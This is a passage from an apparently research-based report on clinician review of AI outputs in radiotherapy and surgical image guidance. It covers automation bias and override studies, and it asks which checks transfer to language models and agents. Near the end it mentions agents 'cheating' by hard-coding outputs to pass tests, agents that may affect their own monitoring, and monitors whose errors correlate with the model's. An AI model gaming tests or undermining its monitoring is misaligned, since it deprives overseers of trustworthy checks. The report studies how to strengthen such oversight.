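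But 1.2% is the rate per outline, and the program can outline 22 structures in the head and neck. If each outline failed independently at that rate, 23% of patients would have at least one gross failure. The true figure is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in unusual patients, but it could still be several percent. The definition of a gross failure is also lenient. An outline of the left parotid gland with a Dice score of 0.6 would pass, although the error might matter if the dose falls steeply nearby. Temple and Rowbottom acknowledge that smaller errors can be clinically significant.

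Newer results show that failure rates depend on the task and the hospital. TotalSegmentator made errors in 4% of the patients in Kehayias and colleagues' retrospective test. The spine tool's outlines were unacceptable for 12% of vertebrae at the hospital that developed it, compared with 16% in London and 23% in Cape Town before the correction. A low failure rate at one hospital is therefore a poor reason to stop inspection at another.

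Human review can also catch mistakes made before the software ran. RO-ILS (2024), a US system for reporting radiotherapy incidents, describes a patient who was due to receive 18 Gy to a neck vertebra in a single session. A physicist reviewing the chart before treatment noticed an earlier error that could have sent the dose to the wrong part of the spine. A check that only compared the outline with the chosen vertebra could have missed this error.

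A hospital could reduce inspection gradually. Temple and Rowbottom suggest counting major corrections in the first 500 uses of each new organ outline. Even if staff found no failures in 500, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The hospital would also need to measure how many failures its automatic check misses, which requires people to keep inspecting a random sample of the outlines the check passes.

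## Clinician review and override

Uncertainty maps, landmark checks and second algorithms can flag a registration, but a clinician still has to decide what to do about it. If nothing flags it, the person who looks at the screen and approves the output is the last check before treatment. An override is a clinician's decision to edit, reject or stop using the system's output. To override a wrong output successfully, the clinician has to:

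1. look at the part that is wrong,
2. notice that it is wrong,
3. correct all of the error, and
4. fall back on working without the system if no correction is good enough.

Failures at these steps compound. Suppose a reviewer looks in the right place 90% of the time, notices the error in 70% of those cases, and then removes half of it. On average, the review removes 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 of the error, or about 32%.

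Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's incorrect output or to correct it too little. It can weaken any of the first three steps. A clinician who trusts an outline may skip some slices, explain away a mismatch, or only partly correct the outline.

### What the rules require

US regulators have cleared contouring and planning software for use by clinicians, who must approve its output. The FDA's July 2026 clearance of Varian's AI Contouring requires hospitals to use it with software for reviewing, editing and accepting its outlines. According to the clearance summary, relatively few of the CT patients in the training and test data were under 50, so outlines for younger patients may need more careful review. The Radiation Planning Assistant, which makes complete treatment plans, has a similar condition. According to the FDA, users import its outlines and plans into their own planning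 software for review, editing and dose recalculation.

In Ethos, the adaptive system described earlier, a physician reviews and approves the candidate plans. According to the clearance summary in Innolitics' *Ethos Treatment Management (3.0); Ethos Treatment Planning (2.0)* (2024), a software failure could directly cause serious injury or death. Varian accepted an outlining network for the product if at least 80% of test cases needed minor edits or none. A network could therefore pass even if one case in five needed larger edits, which the reviewer would have to make.

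In its professional guidance, AAPM's Task Group 132 also recommends that the treating radiation oncologist do the final review of a registration and correct any remaining error or allow for it in the margin, according to *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026).

The EU's AI Act names automation bias explicitly. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing them to:

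- understand the system's limits and interpret its output,
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much,
- disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The EU postponed the product date from 2 August 2027 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

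Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the AI Act's high-risk rules will cover AI devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law, as most do. But the Commission has proposed a reform of device law that would limit the Act's role for medical devices, so the requirements could change again before 2028.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, which neglects how a system's design and the setting where people use it can cause automation bias.

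### Who looks

Radiation oncologists are often absent from adaptive sessions. In *Early Experience Comparing Reduced Planning Target Volume Margins*, a study of bladder cancer, the treating physician attended one session a week and reviewed the others afterwards. When the physician was absent, a rotating team of physicists edited the outlines and chose the plan.

*Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* describes a lung clinic where an oncologist leads the first of 15 sessions and at least one each week. After each of the remaining sessions, staff check the outlines, the plan and the image match offline the same day. The clinic considers this safe because the software copies the target rigidly and only an oncologist may change it.

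Some clinics delegate more. *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy* describes a clinic where radiation therapists took over all the adaptive tasks after two years of experience and structured training. An oncologist attends the first session and then reviews only those in which the therapists raise a concern. The clinic found the therapists as accurate as the oncologists. But if the therapists miss an error after the first session, no oncologist will see it before treatment.

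Learned models can also change who reviews. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, clinical oncologists reviewed all the hand-drawn outlines, but they did the first review of only 38% of the AI outlines. Dosimetrists, who specialise in planning the dose, did 43%. Of 396 sets of AI outlines, 16% needed no edits, 64% needed minor ones and 20% needed moderate or major ones. Reviewers evidently check the outlines, but the number of edits doesn't show how many errors they missed.

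### Planted errors in automated plans

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested in one study whether reviewers look and whether they notice errors. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which draws the outlines and makes the plan after a user enters the dose, targets and margins. They generated plans for 20 prostate patients and deliberately entered wrong values for five of them. Two plans had a prescribed dose of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy. Four, including one of those two, had a margin around the prostate of 3 mm in every direction instead of 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm elsewhere.

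Five medical physicists reviewed all 20 plans in their usual planning software. They had the clinic's written instructions on dose and margins, but not the form with the values the user had entered.

These were user-entry errors, and the software correctly followed the form. The study therefore measures how well physicists review automated plans, which may differ from how well they spot a model's own mistakes. But the margin errors still produced plausible plans. Each plan met its coverage goals for the PTV that the software had drawn, and the problem appeared only when the researchers measured dose against the correct PTV. At least 98% of the prostate PTV should have received 57 Gy, but the median was 56.2 Gy.

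The physicists were fairly good at finding wrong prescriptions, and none flagged a correct one. Court and colleagues give the detection rate as 80%, but their table of planted errors gives 70%. It lists one wrong prescription among the first ten patients, which four of the five physicists found, and one among the last ten, which three found, for a total of 7 detections out of 10. According to the paper's text, there were two wrong prescriptions among the last ten patients, which may explain the discrepancy.

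Wrong margins were much harder. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors, so their reviews failed at looking. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many of the 16 plans with correct margins:

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged | Specificity | Chance of catching all four by flagging as many plans at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
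| A | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 4% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 28% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 63% |

Physicist C caught every wrong margin but flagged 18 of the 20 plans, so the perfect sensitivity is little evidence that C could tell wrong margins from right ones. Physicist A probably could, but if one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, A would still raise about 37 false alarms for every real error.

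The false alarms came partly from how the physicists checked the margins. Two measured them by hand, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape. The third recreated them in other planning software, which expands outlines slightly differently from the software that made the plan.

Court and colleagues also tried two hints, and neither helped. For the last ten patients, they put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the PTV's name, but the reviewers seem to have paid little attention to names. They then added an outline showing a 5 mm expansion to the first ten plans and asked the reviewers to check them again. Specificity did not improve. One physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them, but only after learning that margins were an issue.

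All five physicists worked at the same institution, and the study did not include the oncologists and therapists who would also review a real plan and might catch some of the errors. But the physicists had between three months and ten years of experience, and this made no apparent difference to whether they found the wrong margins.

### Judging a registration with an AI adviser

A second algorithm can advise the reviewer instead of replacing the review. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, tested this on registrations of pelvic CTs to flat X-rays. They trained a network to compare the real X-ray with the one simulated from the registration, and to accept the registration if the average target registration error was below 2 mm. The images came from five cadavers, and they always tested the network on a cadaver left out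 of training.

Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged registrations under three conditions, with 12 tasks in each:

- without help,
- with the network's verdict, and
- with the verdict and two kinds of explanation.

One explanation was a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the network's verdict. The other showed whether the network's output strongly favored a single answer or left both "accept" and "reject" plausible.

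The researchers chose equal numbers of the network's correct acceptances, correct rejections, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. They then weighted the results by how often each type occurred in the full test set.

| Who decided | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 54.7% |
| Participants with the network's verdict | 71% |
| Participants with the verdict and explanations | 68.1% |
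| Network alone | 76% |

The participants did better with the network's help than without it, but worse than the network alone. They usually did well when its verdict was right and struggled to override it when it was wrong. The explanations made them trust the network more and helped modestly with some of its errors, but did not improve overall accuracy. With only 60 judgements per condition, the difference between 71% and 68.1% could easily be chance.

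These percentages are less impressive than they look, because about 72% of the registrations in the full test set were bad, and rejecting every registration would have been about 72% accurate. The participants had no reason to do that, since good and bad registrations were equally common in the cases they saw. Still, overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety here, because the dangerous mistake is accepting a bad registration, and the network accepted about a quarter of the bad ones.

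If reviewers follow the network, their approval adds little protection against its mistakes, because the human and the algorithm then make the same error, as two similar algorithms can. Surgeons might resist bad advice better than the five engineers in the study did, but the study doesn't establish whether they would.

### Correcting only part of the error

Guberina and colleagues measured how much of an error remains after a physician has edited the output. At University Hospital Essen in Germany, they took pairs of CBCTs from adaptive treatments for bladder cancer, one from the start of a session and one from after the team had adapted the plan. Three methods carried the target outline from the earlier scan to the later one:

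- a deformable registration guided by outlines of the bladder and rectum,
- a deformable registration that used both the outlines and image brightness, and
- a rigid copy.

A learned model had drawn the bladder and rectum on the later scan, so its mistakes could affect the two deformable methods.

The researchers searched 213 sessions for segments of the target's edge that the two deformable methods placed more than 5 mm apart. They chose 13 of these segments from ten sessions, all close to features such as the edge of the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. Aligning the two scans rigidly at these features gave the true position of each segment.

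Thirteen physicians edited the outlines with the two scans side by side, as they would during treatment. Each worked through the ten sessions three times within three months, starting from a different method's outlines each time. The order was random, and the physicians did not know which method had produced each outline. They had up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

The initial outline influenced the final one, even after physicians edited it. The method that was worse before editing was still worse afterwards in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). If the physicians had fully corrected the outlines, the starting point would have made no difference, and the figure would have been about half. The difficulty of the anatomy cannot explain this result, because the same physicians edited the same scans from different starting points.

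On average, 70% of the initial error remained. For an outline that starts 10 mm from the truth, that means:

| Who edited the outline | Share of error left | Error left from 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Best physician | 43% | 4.3 mm |
| Average physician | 70% | 7.0 mm |
| Least effective physician | 103% | 10.3 mm |
| Consensus of all the physicians | 62% | 6.2 mm |

Individual edits varied around these figures by about 2 mm. The study measured only the final outlines, so the 70% includes both errors the physicians missed and errors they noticed but didn't correct enough.

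A program combined the physicians' edited outlines for each method into a consensus, which was not significantly better than the average physician. Pooling reduces errors that differ from person to person, but these physicians had all started from the same wrong outline and tended to stay too close to it. A second reviewer who starts from the same output may therefore add less than a hospital expects. Article 14 requires two people to verify matches separately in some uses of remote biometric identification, and the benefit there also depends on whether the second person can judge independently.

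### How much the remaining error matters

The physicians did respond to bad outlines, making larger edits to the worse method's outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons. Those with at least two years of contouring experience left about 1.2 to 1.3 mm less of a 10 mm error uncorrected than those with under two years.

The researchers also chose segments where the methods disagreed badly, so errors in an average session would be smaller. On the rest of the target's surface, the two deformable methods typically differed by 1.8 mm. About 75% of that difference also remained after editing, though the true position was unknown and physicians may reasonably have left such small differences alone.

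The safety margin compensates for some of the error that remains after editing. Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the volumes inside the true target but outside the outlined one, using the equivalent uniform dose, which gives extra weight to cold spots. With a 3 mm margin, editing reduced the share of these volumes that received less than 95% of the prescribed dose from 38% to 23%. The share after editing was 15% with a 5 mm margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. These volumes were typically 1.4% of the target, but even a small cold spot can allow a tumour to survive.

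A larger margin defeats part of the purpose of adaptive radiotherapy, which is to irradiate less healthy tissue. If 70% of the error remains across the whole target, as it did on the test segments, the part of the margin that covers changes in anatomy could shrink by only about 30%. Guberina and colleagues recommend including the uncorrected error when calculating the PTV margin.

The remaining error matters most if it is systematic, for example if an algorithm misses the same edge of the bladder every day. The study simulated treatment at one hospital, so it is unclear how large the effect would be elsewhere or what consequences it would have for patients.

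### Edited outlines that agree with each other

Doctors agree more when they start from the same AI outline, but this does not show that their outlines are accurate. In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans. They first drew the outlines from scratch, then two months later edited outlines from a commercial network without seeing their earlier work.

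In 15 patients, the two oncologists' prostate outlines overlapped more when they edited (Dice 0.89) than when they drew from scratch (Dice 0.78). The researchers then compared the outlines for 25 patients with a reference that three experts had agreed on. In the table, 95% of the outline's surface lies within the listed distance of the reference.

| Prostate outline | Dice with the reference | Distance from the reference |
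|---|---|---|
| Network, unedited | 0.74 | 9.7 mm |
| First oncologist, from scratch | 0.85 | 5.8 mm |
| First oncologist, editing | 0.81 | 8.3 mm |
| Second oncologist, from scratch | 0.83 | 5.4 mm |
| Second oncologist, editing | 0.80 | 11.8 mm |

Both oncologists improved the Dice score of the network's outlines by editing them, but the edited outlines still scored lower than the ones each oncologist drew from scratch. On the distance measure, the second oncologist's edited outlines were worse than the network's originals. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, edited outlines overlapped with the reference about as well as hand-drawn ones, or slightly better.

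Arjmandi and colleagues point out that this may not be automation bias. The oncologists may have seen the remaining errors and judged the outlines good enough, given the time further editing would take. The study recorded only the outlines, so it cannot show whether the oncologists left an error deliberately or missed it. The experts also made the reference by hand, which may have favoured hand-drawn outlines.

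The dose results give some support to the "good enough" explanation. When the researchers made new treatment plans for each set of outlines, all the plans met the clinic's goals. But a plan can meet its goals for a target that is in the wrong place, as the plans with wrong margins did in Court and colleagues' study.

The researchers also applied the plan made for the reference outline to the other outlines. Both the hand-drawn and edited targets received less dose than the reference, but the edited targets received more than the hand-drawn ones on average, despite their lower Dice scores. The network had drawn the middle of the prostate too small, so more of the outlined volume fell inside the high-dose region. A good dose figure for a target that is too small does not measure the dose to the tissue left outside it.

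### Working without the system

Sometimes the right response is to reject the output altogether. This is only practical if staff have another way to treat the patient and enough time to use it.

In adaptive radiotherapy, Ethos computes a scheduled plan at each session as a built-in alternative to the adapted plan. A team that distrusts the adapted plan can deliver the scheduled one, move the patient or postpone the session.

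The scheduled plan is not a fully independent fallback. In *Early Experience*, the software calculated the dose for both plans on the same synthetic CT. An error in that image could make both calculations wrong, and comparing the plans might not reveal it. The scheduled plan may also have the small margins intended for daily adaptation, so it could miss part of the target if the bladder has changed shape. For comparison with adaptive treatment, the same study used conventional plans with 1.5 cm margins. A clinic could prepare a plan of that kind in advance as a safer fallback.

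In surgery, a surgeon who loses confidence in the navigation can register the patient again, take a new image or rely on visible anatomy. A stop button like the one Article 14 describes is less useful in surgery than in radiotherapy. Switching off a radiation beam leaves the patient fairly safe, but a surgeon who switches off the navigation screen halfway through drilling still needs to know where the drill is. The team therefore needs to choose its fallback beforehand.

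None of the four review experiments described here tested this last step. Participants could flag or edit an output, but they never had to finish a treatment without it.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

After their study, Court and colleagues asked the participants how to prevent margin errors. The group ranked default values highest, followed by alerts, checklists, automated verification, training and warnings in the user guide. This is a ranking of opinions, and the researchers did not test any of the six. Ordering the main remedies by evidence that they catch or prevent real errors gives a different result:

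| Remedy | Step it helps | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Automated verification | Looking and noticing | A CBCT detector found misalignments that staff had not reported, but with many false alarms |
| Drawing first without the model | Noticing and correcting | Two oncologists were more accurate on the prostate from scratch than when editing |
| Checklists | Looking | Earlier studies support them for plan checks, but they don't make a difficult judgement easier |
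| Alerts | Looking | Earlier studies support timely warnings, but too many lead people to ignore them |
| Default values | None, as they prevent the error | The participants' first choice, not yet tested in this system |
| Logging overrides | None during the session | Can reveal changes over time, but not errors that everyone misses |

Automated verification would suit the margin problem well, because a program can measure the distance between the target and the PTV in every direction, which the physicists found hard to do by hand. Court and colleagues consider it reasonable for different planning programs to agree to within 1 mm. In most directions the planted margins were 3 mm too small, so a check with a 1 mm tolerance should separate them from correct ones. Towards the back they were only 1 mm too small, which such a check might miss. The program would also need to take the correct margin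 from the clinic's instructions. If it took the margin from the form that the user filled in, it would not catch the user's mistake.

A checklist can prompt reviewers to check an item but may not help them notice errors in it. It would probably have prompted the two physicists who ignored margins to check them, but they might then have raised as many false alarms as their colleagues. The timing of a review can also matter. *Best Practice*, a guide to planning on Ethos, recommends having a physicist review the outlines and planning template before planning starts. It cites a retrospective study in which this early review shortened planning because staff caught errors sooner.

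Default values and alerts address errors in the numbers users enter. The Radiation Planning Assistant's developers are adding default margins for each institution and a warning when someone changes them. Neither would stop a learned model from misdrawing an organ or a registration from matching the wrong vertebra.

A clinician who draws first commits to an outline before seeing the model's. The evidence from Arjmandi and colleagues is indirect, because their oncologists either drew an outline from scratch or edited the network's, and never compared their own with the network's in the same task. Drawing everything first would also remove most of the time the software saves. A clinic could instead ask clinicians to draw only the edge that matters most, or to draw a random sample of cases in full.

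Logging corrections is easy, because the software already has both the original output and the edited version. Arjmandi and colleagues cite work by Nealon and others suggesting that the frequency of corrections can reveal a decline in the performance of the model or its users. For example, a sudden rise in edits after a scanner upgrade would be a reason to investigate.

A fall in edits is harder to interpret. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on outlining for radiologists, advises tracking both overlap scores and the time people spend on adjustments. If the same model's overlap score rises while adjustment time falls, automation bias may be the cause. The networks in Ethos do not learn during use, so fewer edits would not mean they had improved with practice. But the cases might have become easier, or the staff faster at editing.

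To distinguish these explanations, a department needs some cases where it knows the right answer independently. It could have clinicians outline a random sample without the model and compare the results, or plant errors in practice cases as Court and colleagues did. With planted errors, the department can also estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss, which it cannot do from a log of overrides.

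## Conditions under which these checks work on other AI systems

According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), some principles from nuclear power are useful for AI, such as layering safety measures that differ in design. But many specific measures do not transfer, partly because AI systems can fail in more varied ways than reactors. The checks on registration may transfer just as unevenly. They depend on facts about patients, images and treatments, and will work on another AI system only if similar facts hold there.

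The argument for carrying them over has six premises:

1. **Independent measurement:** someone can measure the truth at run time by a route that does not pass through the model.
2. **Scale and tolerance:** errors have a size, and harm determines how large an error is acceptable.
3. **Neighbouring points:** a correct output at one point is evidence that nearby outputs are correct.
4. **Separate errors:** the checker and the model do not make the same mistakes.
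5. **Safe fallback:** people have something safer to do when a check fails.
6. **Able reviewer:** the person in charge has the time and skill to use the check.

Researchers in safety engineering, machine learning and human oversight have separately described conditions similar to several of these. The wording of the list, the link between each condition and a clinical practice, and the conclusions about the four test cases below are this report's own analysis.

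### What landmark checks and alarms depend on

A landmark check requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the model. The surgeon can feel the pointer touching the patient's nose, whatever the screen shows. Without such a measurement, the check only compares the model with itself.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neural network's output is hard to check in computer vision because no simple alternative can do the network's job. The paper uses the example of a network that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft lands. Engineers can check whether the weather and the aircraft's position are within the network's design limits, and whether the image resembles the training images, but neither test measures whether the network has found the runway. Unusual input is at best a rough proxy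 for error, because a network can succeed on strange images and fail on ordinary ones.

In image guidance, this premise holds well for the skull, only partly for soft tissue, and not at all for tissue the surgeon has removed.

Alarms and safety margins need a scale and a tolerance. A radiotherapy team can stop treatment at a 5 mm error because a larger one may put the tumour outside the margin. Without a tolerance, staff cannot tell which errors justify stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends specifying a signal, a threshold, a response, a deadline and a responsible authority for each condition that a monitor watches.

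The threshold should depend on the possible harm. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that engineers can use a system's specific purpose to identify its hazards and work out how dependable it must be. This is harder for a general-purpose language model, which people use for many tasks. Even in radiotherapy, millimetres are an imperfect measure of harm, since the same error matters more where the dose falls steeply.

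A check at a few landmarks also relies on neighbouring points having similar errors. Geometry guarantees this for rigid registration, where six numbers determine the error everywhere, but for deformable registration it is an assumption about how tissue moves, which can be wrong in a small region.

The premise that similar inputs produce similar outputs mostly fails for software. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contrasts software with traditional engineering products, many of which follow continuous functions. A small change in input to those products always causes a small change in output, so engineers can test some points and trust the ones between. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and a correct result in one is little evidence about the next.

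Without this premise, a spot check can only estimate how often the model is wrong. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer needs to check about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Finding none would not show that any particular unchecked output was correct.

### What second algorithms and overrides depend on

A second algorithm is useful to the extent that its errors are separate from the model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If the model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the checker accepts a share p₂, the share that both accept is

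p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's errors and the checker's. Suppose the model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. In the worst case, the model accepts every false claim that the checker accepts, so 5% get past both.

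Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million test cases. In 1,255 cases, more than one version failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently.

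Some students made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one program left out 180 degrees. The students worked separately but found the same parts of the problem hard. Language models also share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

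Checkers can also fail together with the system they monitor because both depend on the same outside source, such as GPS. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests giving the checker a different type of input, which provides some protection. Image guidance only partly meets this condition, since many checkers use the same two scans as the registration program.

An override needs a safe fallback. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written signalling programs and switched the lights to red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the flap controls disconnected if two programs disagreed for long enough, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because its fallback was safe.

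The fallback also has to work in the time available, so a check must raise the alarm while the fallback can still prevent harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. A check for collisions would pass because the car has not hit anything yet, but it is too late to brake.

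*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, warns that a single fault can disable both the check and the fallback. Ethos has a weakness of this kind because its adapted and scheduled plans share a synthetic CT. Surgery may have no quick fallback.

Finally, every check that ends in a human decision needs a capable reviewer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four requirements: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes staying attentive, which may be impossible for someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles when almost nothing happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the intervention must be feasible given the time and effort it takes.

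If the reviewer lacks these things, approval becomes a formality. Image guidance also meets this condition only partly, since the physicians in the Essen study left most of the initial error in the outlines they edited.

### A mathematical proof checked by computer

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. It gives an independent measurement because its result does not depend on the model that wrote the proof. It checks every step, so nobody has to assume a step is correct because the previous one was. The check needs no tolerance, since a proof either passes or fails. If a proof fails, mathematicians can treat the theorem as unproved and keep working.

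A passed check settles the formal statement. Mathematicians still need to know that this statement is the theorem they meant, because a formal certificate covers only what its specification expresses, as Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, notes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of a standard theorem, which says that a continuous function on a suitable set of points reaches a highest value:

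- One version is faithful.
- Another leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the statement false.
- The remaining version is trivially true and has nothing to do with the theorem.

Lean would reject any proof of the false version but accept a proof of the trivial one. A mathematician can catch the trivial version by reading the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

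The problem is harder when checking an argument written in ordinary language. A language model often translates the argument into Lean, and it may repair a mistake on the way, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction". In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a chatbot received a true theorem with a written proof that contained an error about the roots of a polynomial. It returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem, even though the written proof was wrong.

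Software that translates proofs into a formal language to check them is more likely to change a step's meaning when the step is wrong, which is when the check matters most. *LeanSide* (2026) studied a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps and 18 of 1,038 correct ones, so the rate was about eleven times as high for incorrect steps. One common cause was that a student's small mistake stopped the Lean statement from compiling, and the software changed the statement until it compiled.

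### A clinical note summarised by a language model

A hospital might use a language model to shorten a ten-page record to half a page. The original record is an independent check on the summary, since a nurse can look up whether the record lists a penicillin allergy. But the record may be wrong about the patient, and the nurse can find that out only from the patient, a test or another source.

Errors in a text summary have no common scale. A wrong dose could be fatal, while a wrong appointment time may be only a nuisance. A correct sentence is also weak evidence that the next one is correct, because a summary can give the right allergy and then the wrong dose. A reader might miss the wrong dose if the rest of the text was accurate.

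A second language model could check the summary, but it might misread the same ambiguous abbreviation. A program that compares the drugs in the summary with the pharmacy's prescription list would be more independent, though it would check only the drugs.

Clinicians have a simple fallback, which is to read the original record. They have the skill to review the summary but may not have the time, because the hospital introduced summaries to save them from reading the record. Omissions add to the review time, because a clinician can find false statements by checking each sentence of the summary against the record, but has to read the rest of the record to find what the summary left out.

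### A code change made by an agent

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, such as editing a program and running it. Testing the changed program measures what the code does, but this measurement is independent of the agent only if other people wrote the tests and the agent did not edit them. Even independent tests can mislead. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that evaluations need to check whether agents are "cheating", for example by hard-coding the outputs needed to pass the tests.

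Some errors, such as delays, can be measured on a scale, but the size of a code change is a poor guide to its harm. In one program that Knight and Leveson tested, one wrong letter made the program use the wrong point's coordinate. The program had passed a 200-case acceptance test, but this fault caused 1,297 failures in the million later tests. At that failure rate, a program has about a 77% chance of passing 200 random tests.

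Developers can usually restore the previous version of the code, but this does not undo everything the new version did while it was running. Gopinath points out that a model's output has more serious consequences when it directly starts a payment or modifies a database than when it is only advice. Restoring the code would not reverse such a payment. Falling back to the previous version is therefore much better before the change goes live than afterwards. Experienced programmers can review a change, but they may not have time to review a long one.

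### A judgement of research quality

Suppose a funder uses a language model to choose the best five of 50 research proposals. No one can check that day whether the choice was right. Useful results or failed replications may appear years later, and the 45 rejected projects may never produce any evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby count research among the tasks whose correctness is hard to specify and hard to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists properties that make a task verifiable, and research quality lacks the first two, which are general agreement on what a good solution is and a fast way to check one.

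Reviewers can score proposals from 1 to 10, but a two-point difference does not correspond to a known harm. A sound judgement of one proposal also does not show that the model has judged a similar one well. A second model or a human expert could give another opinion, but it might match the first only because both reviewers prefer fashionable topics. Without an independent measurement, the funder could not tell whether they agreed for that reason or because they were accurate.

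The funder can fall back on a panel of experts who decide without the model, but this is slower and their judgement may also be wrong. Reviewers can still check parts of a proposal, such as its calculations and whether the papers it cites exist.

### The premises compared

| Premise | Computer-checked proof | Clinical summary | Agent's code change | Research judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Yes, for the formal statement | Partly, from the record | Partly, from tests the agent did not write | No, or only years later |
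| Scale and tolerance | Not needed | Partly, by type of error | Partly, for measurable behaviour | No |
| Neighbouring points | Not needed, as Lean checks every step | No | No | No |
| Separate errors | Yes for the proof, less so for the translation | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Safe fallback | Yes | Yes, the original record | Yes before release, partly afterwards | Partly, a panel of experts |
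| Able reviewer | Yes, if the statement is short | Skill yes, time uncertain | Partly, depending on the length | Partly, as experts can disagree |

Each check depends on different conditions, so failing one condition does not rule out every check. Because a correct sentence in a summary is no evidence about the next one, a hospital cannot check three sentences and trust the rest, the way a surgeon can with three well-spaced landmarks on a skull. It can still compare every drug in the summary with the prescription list.

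### Two objections

One objection is that a team can reject a registration for being 6 mm off, but has no comparable way to measure how far a summary is from the truth.

Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by splitting the output into claims and checking each one. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs, separating each proof into local steps and using Lean to check them. It treats a Lean result as strong evidence only if the software has chosen the right step and translated it faithfully. Splitting a clinical summary would need similar care, because "no history of stroke" takes on the opposite meaning if the software drops "no".

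The share of correct claims does not measure harm. A summary with 39 correct claims out of 40 scores 97.5%, even if the remaining claim gives ten times the right dose. Organ overlap has the same weakness. A hospital could instead set a separate tolerance for each type of claim, accepting no errors in drugs, doses or allergies but some in less important details. It would also have to list the important claims in the original record and look for each one in the summary, because checking only the summary's claims would miss omissions.

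The other objection is that a check that works well on registration could work less well on an agent, because an agent, unlike a registration error, may be able to affect its own monitoring.

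## Evidence from language models and AI agents

A check can also miss a model's errors when the model has not tampered with its monitoring, because the model repeats the same mistake every time or because the checker makes that mistake too. Researchers have measured how often this happens with language models, usually on questions with known answers. Medical questions are the closest match to image guidance, since a doctor may act on a fluent but wrong answer as a surgeon may act on a plausible but wrong overlay.

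### Semantic entropy

A registration uncertainty map comes from the spread of several mappings. Semantic entropy does the same with text, and measures how much a language model's answers differ in meaning when someone asks the same question repeatedly:

1. Ask the model the question several times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A separate model estimates whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other.
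3. Find the share p of the answers in each group and compute the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p.

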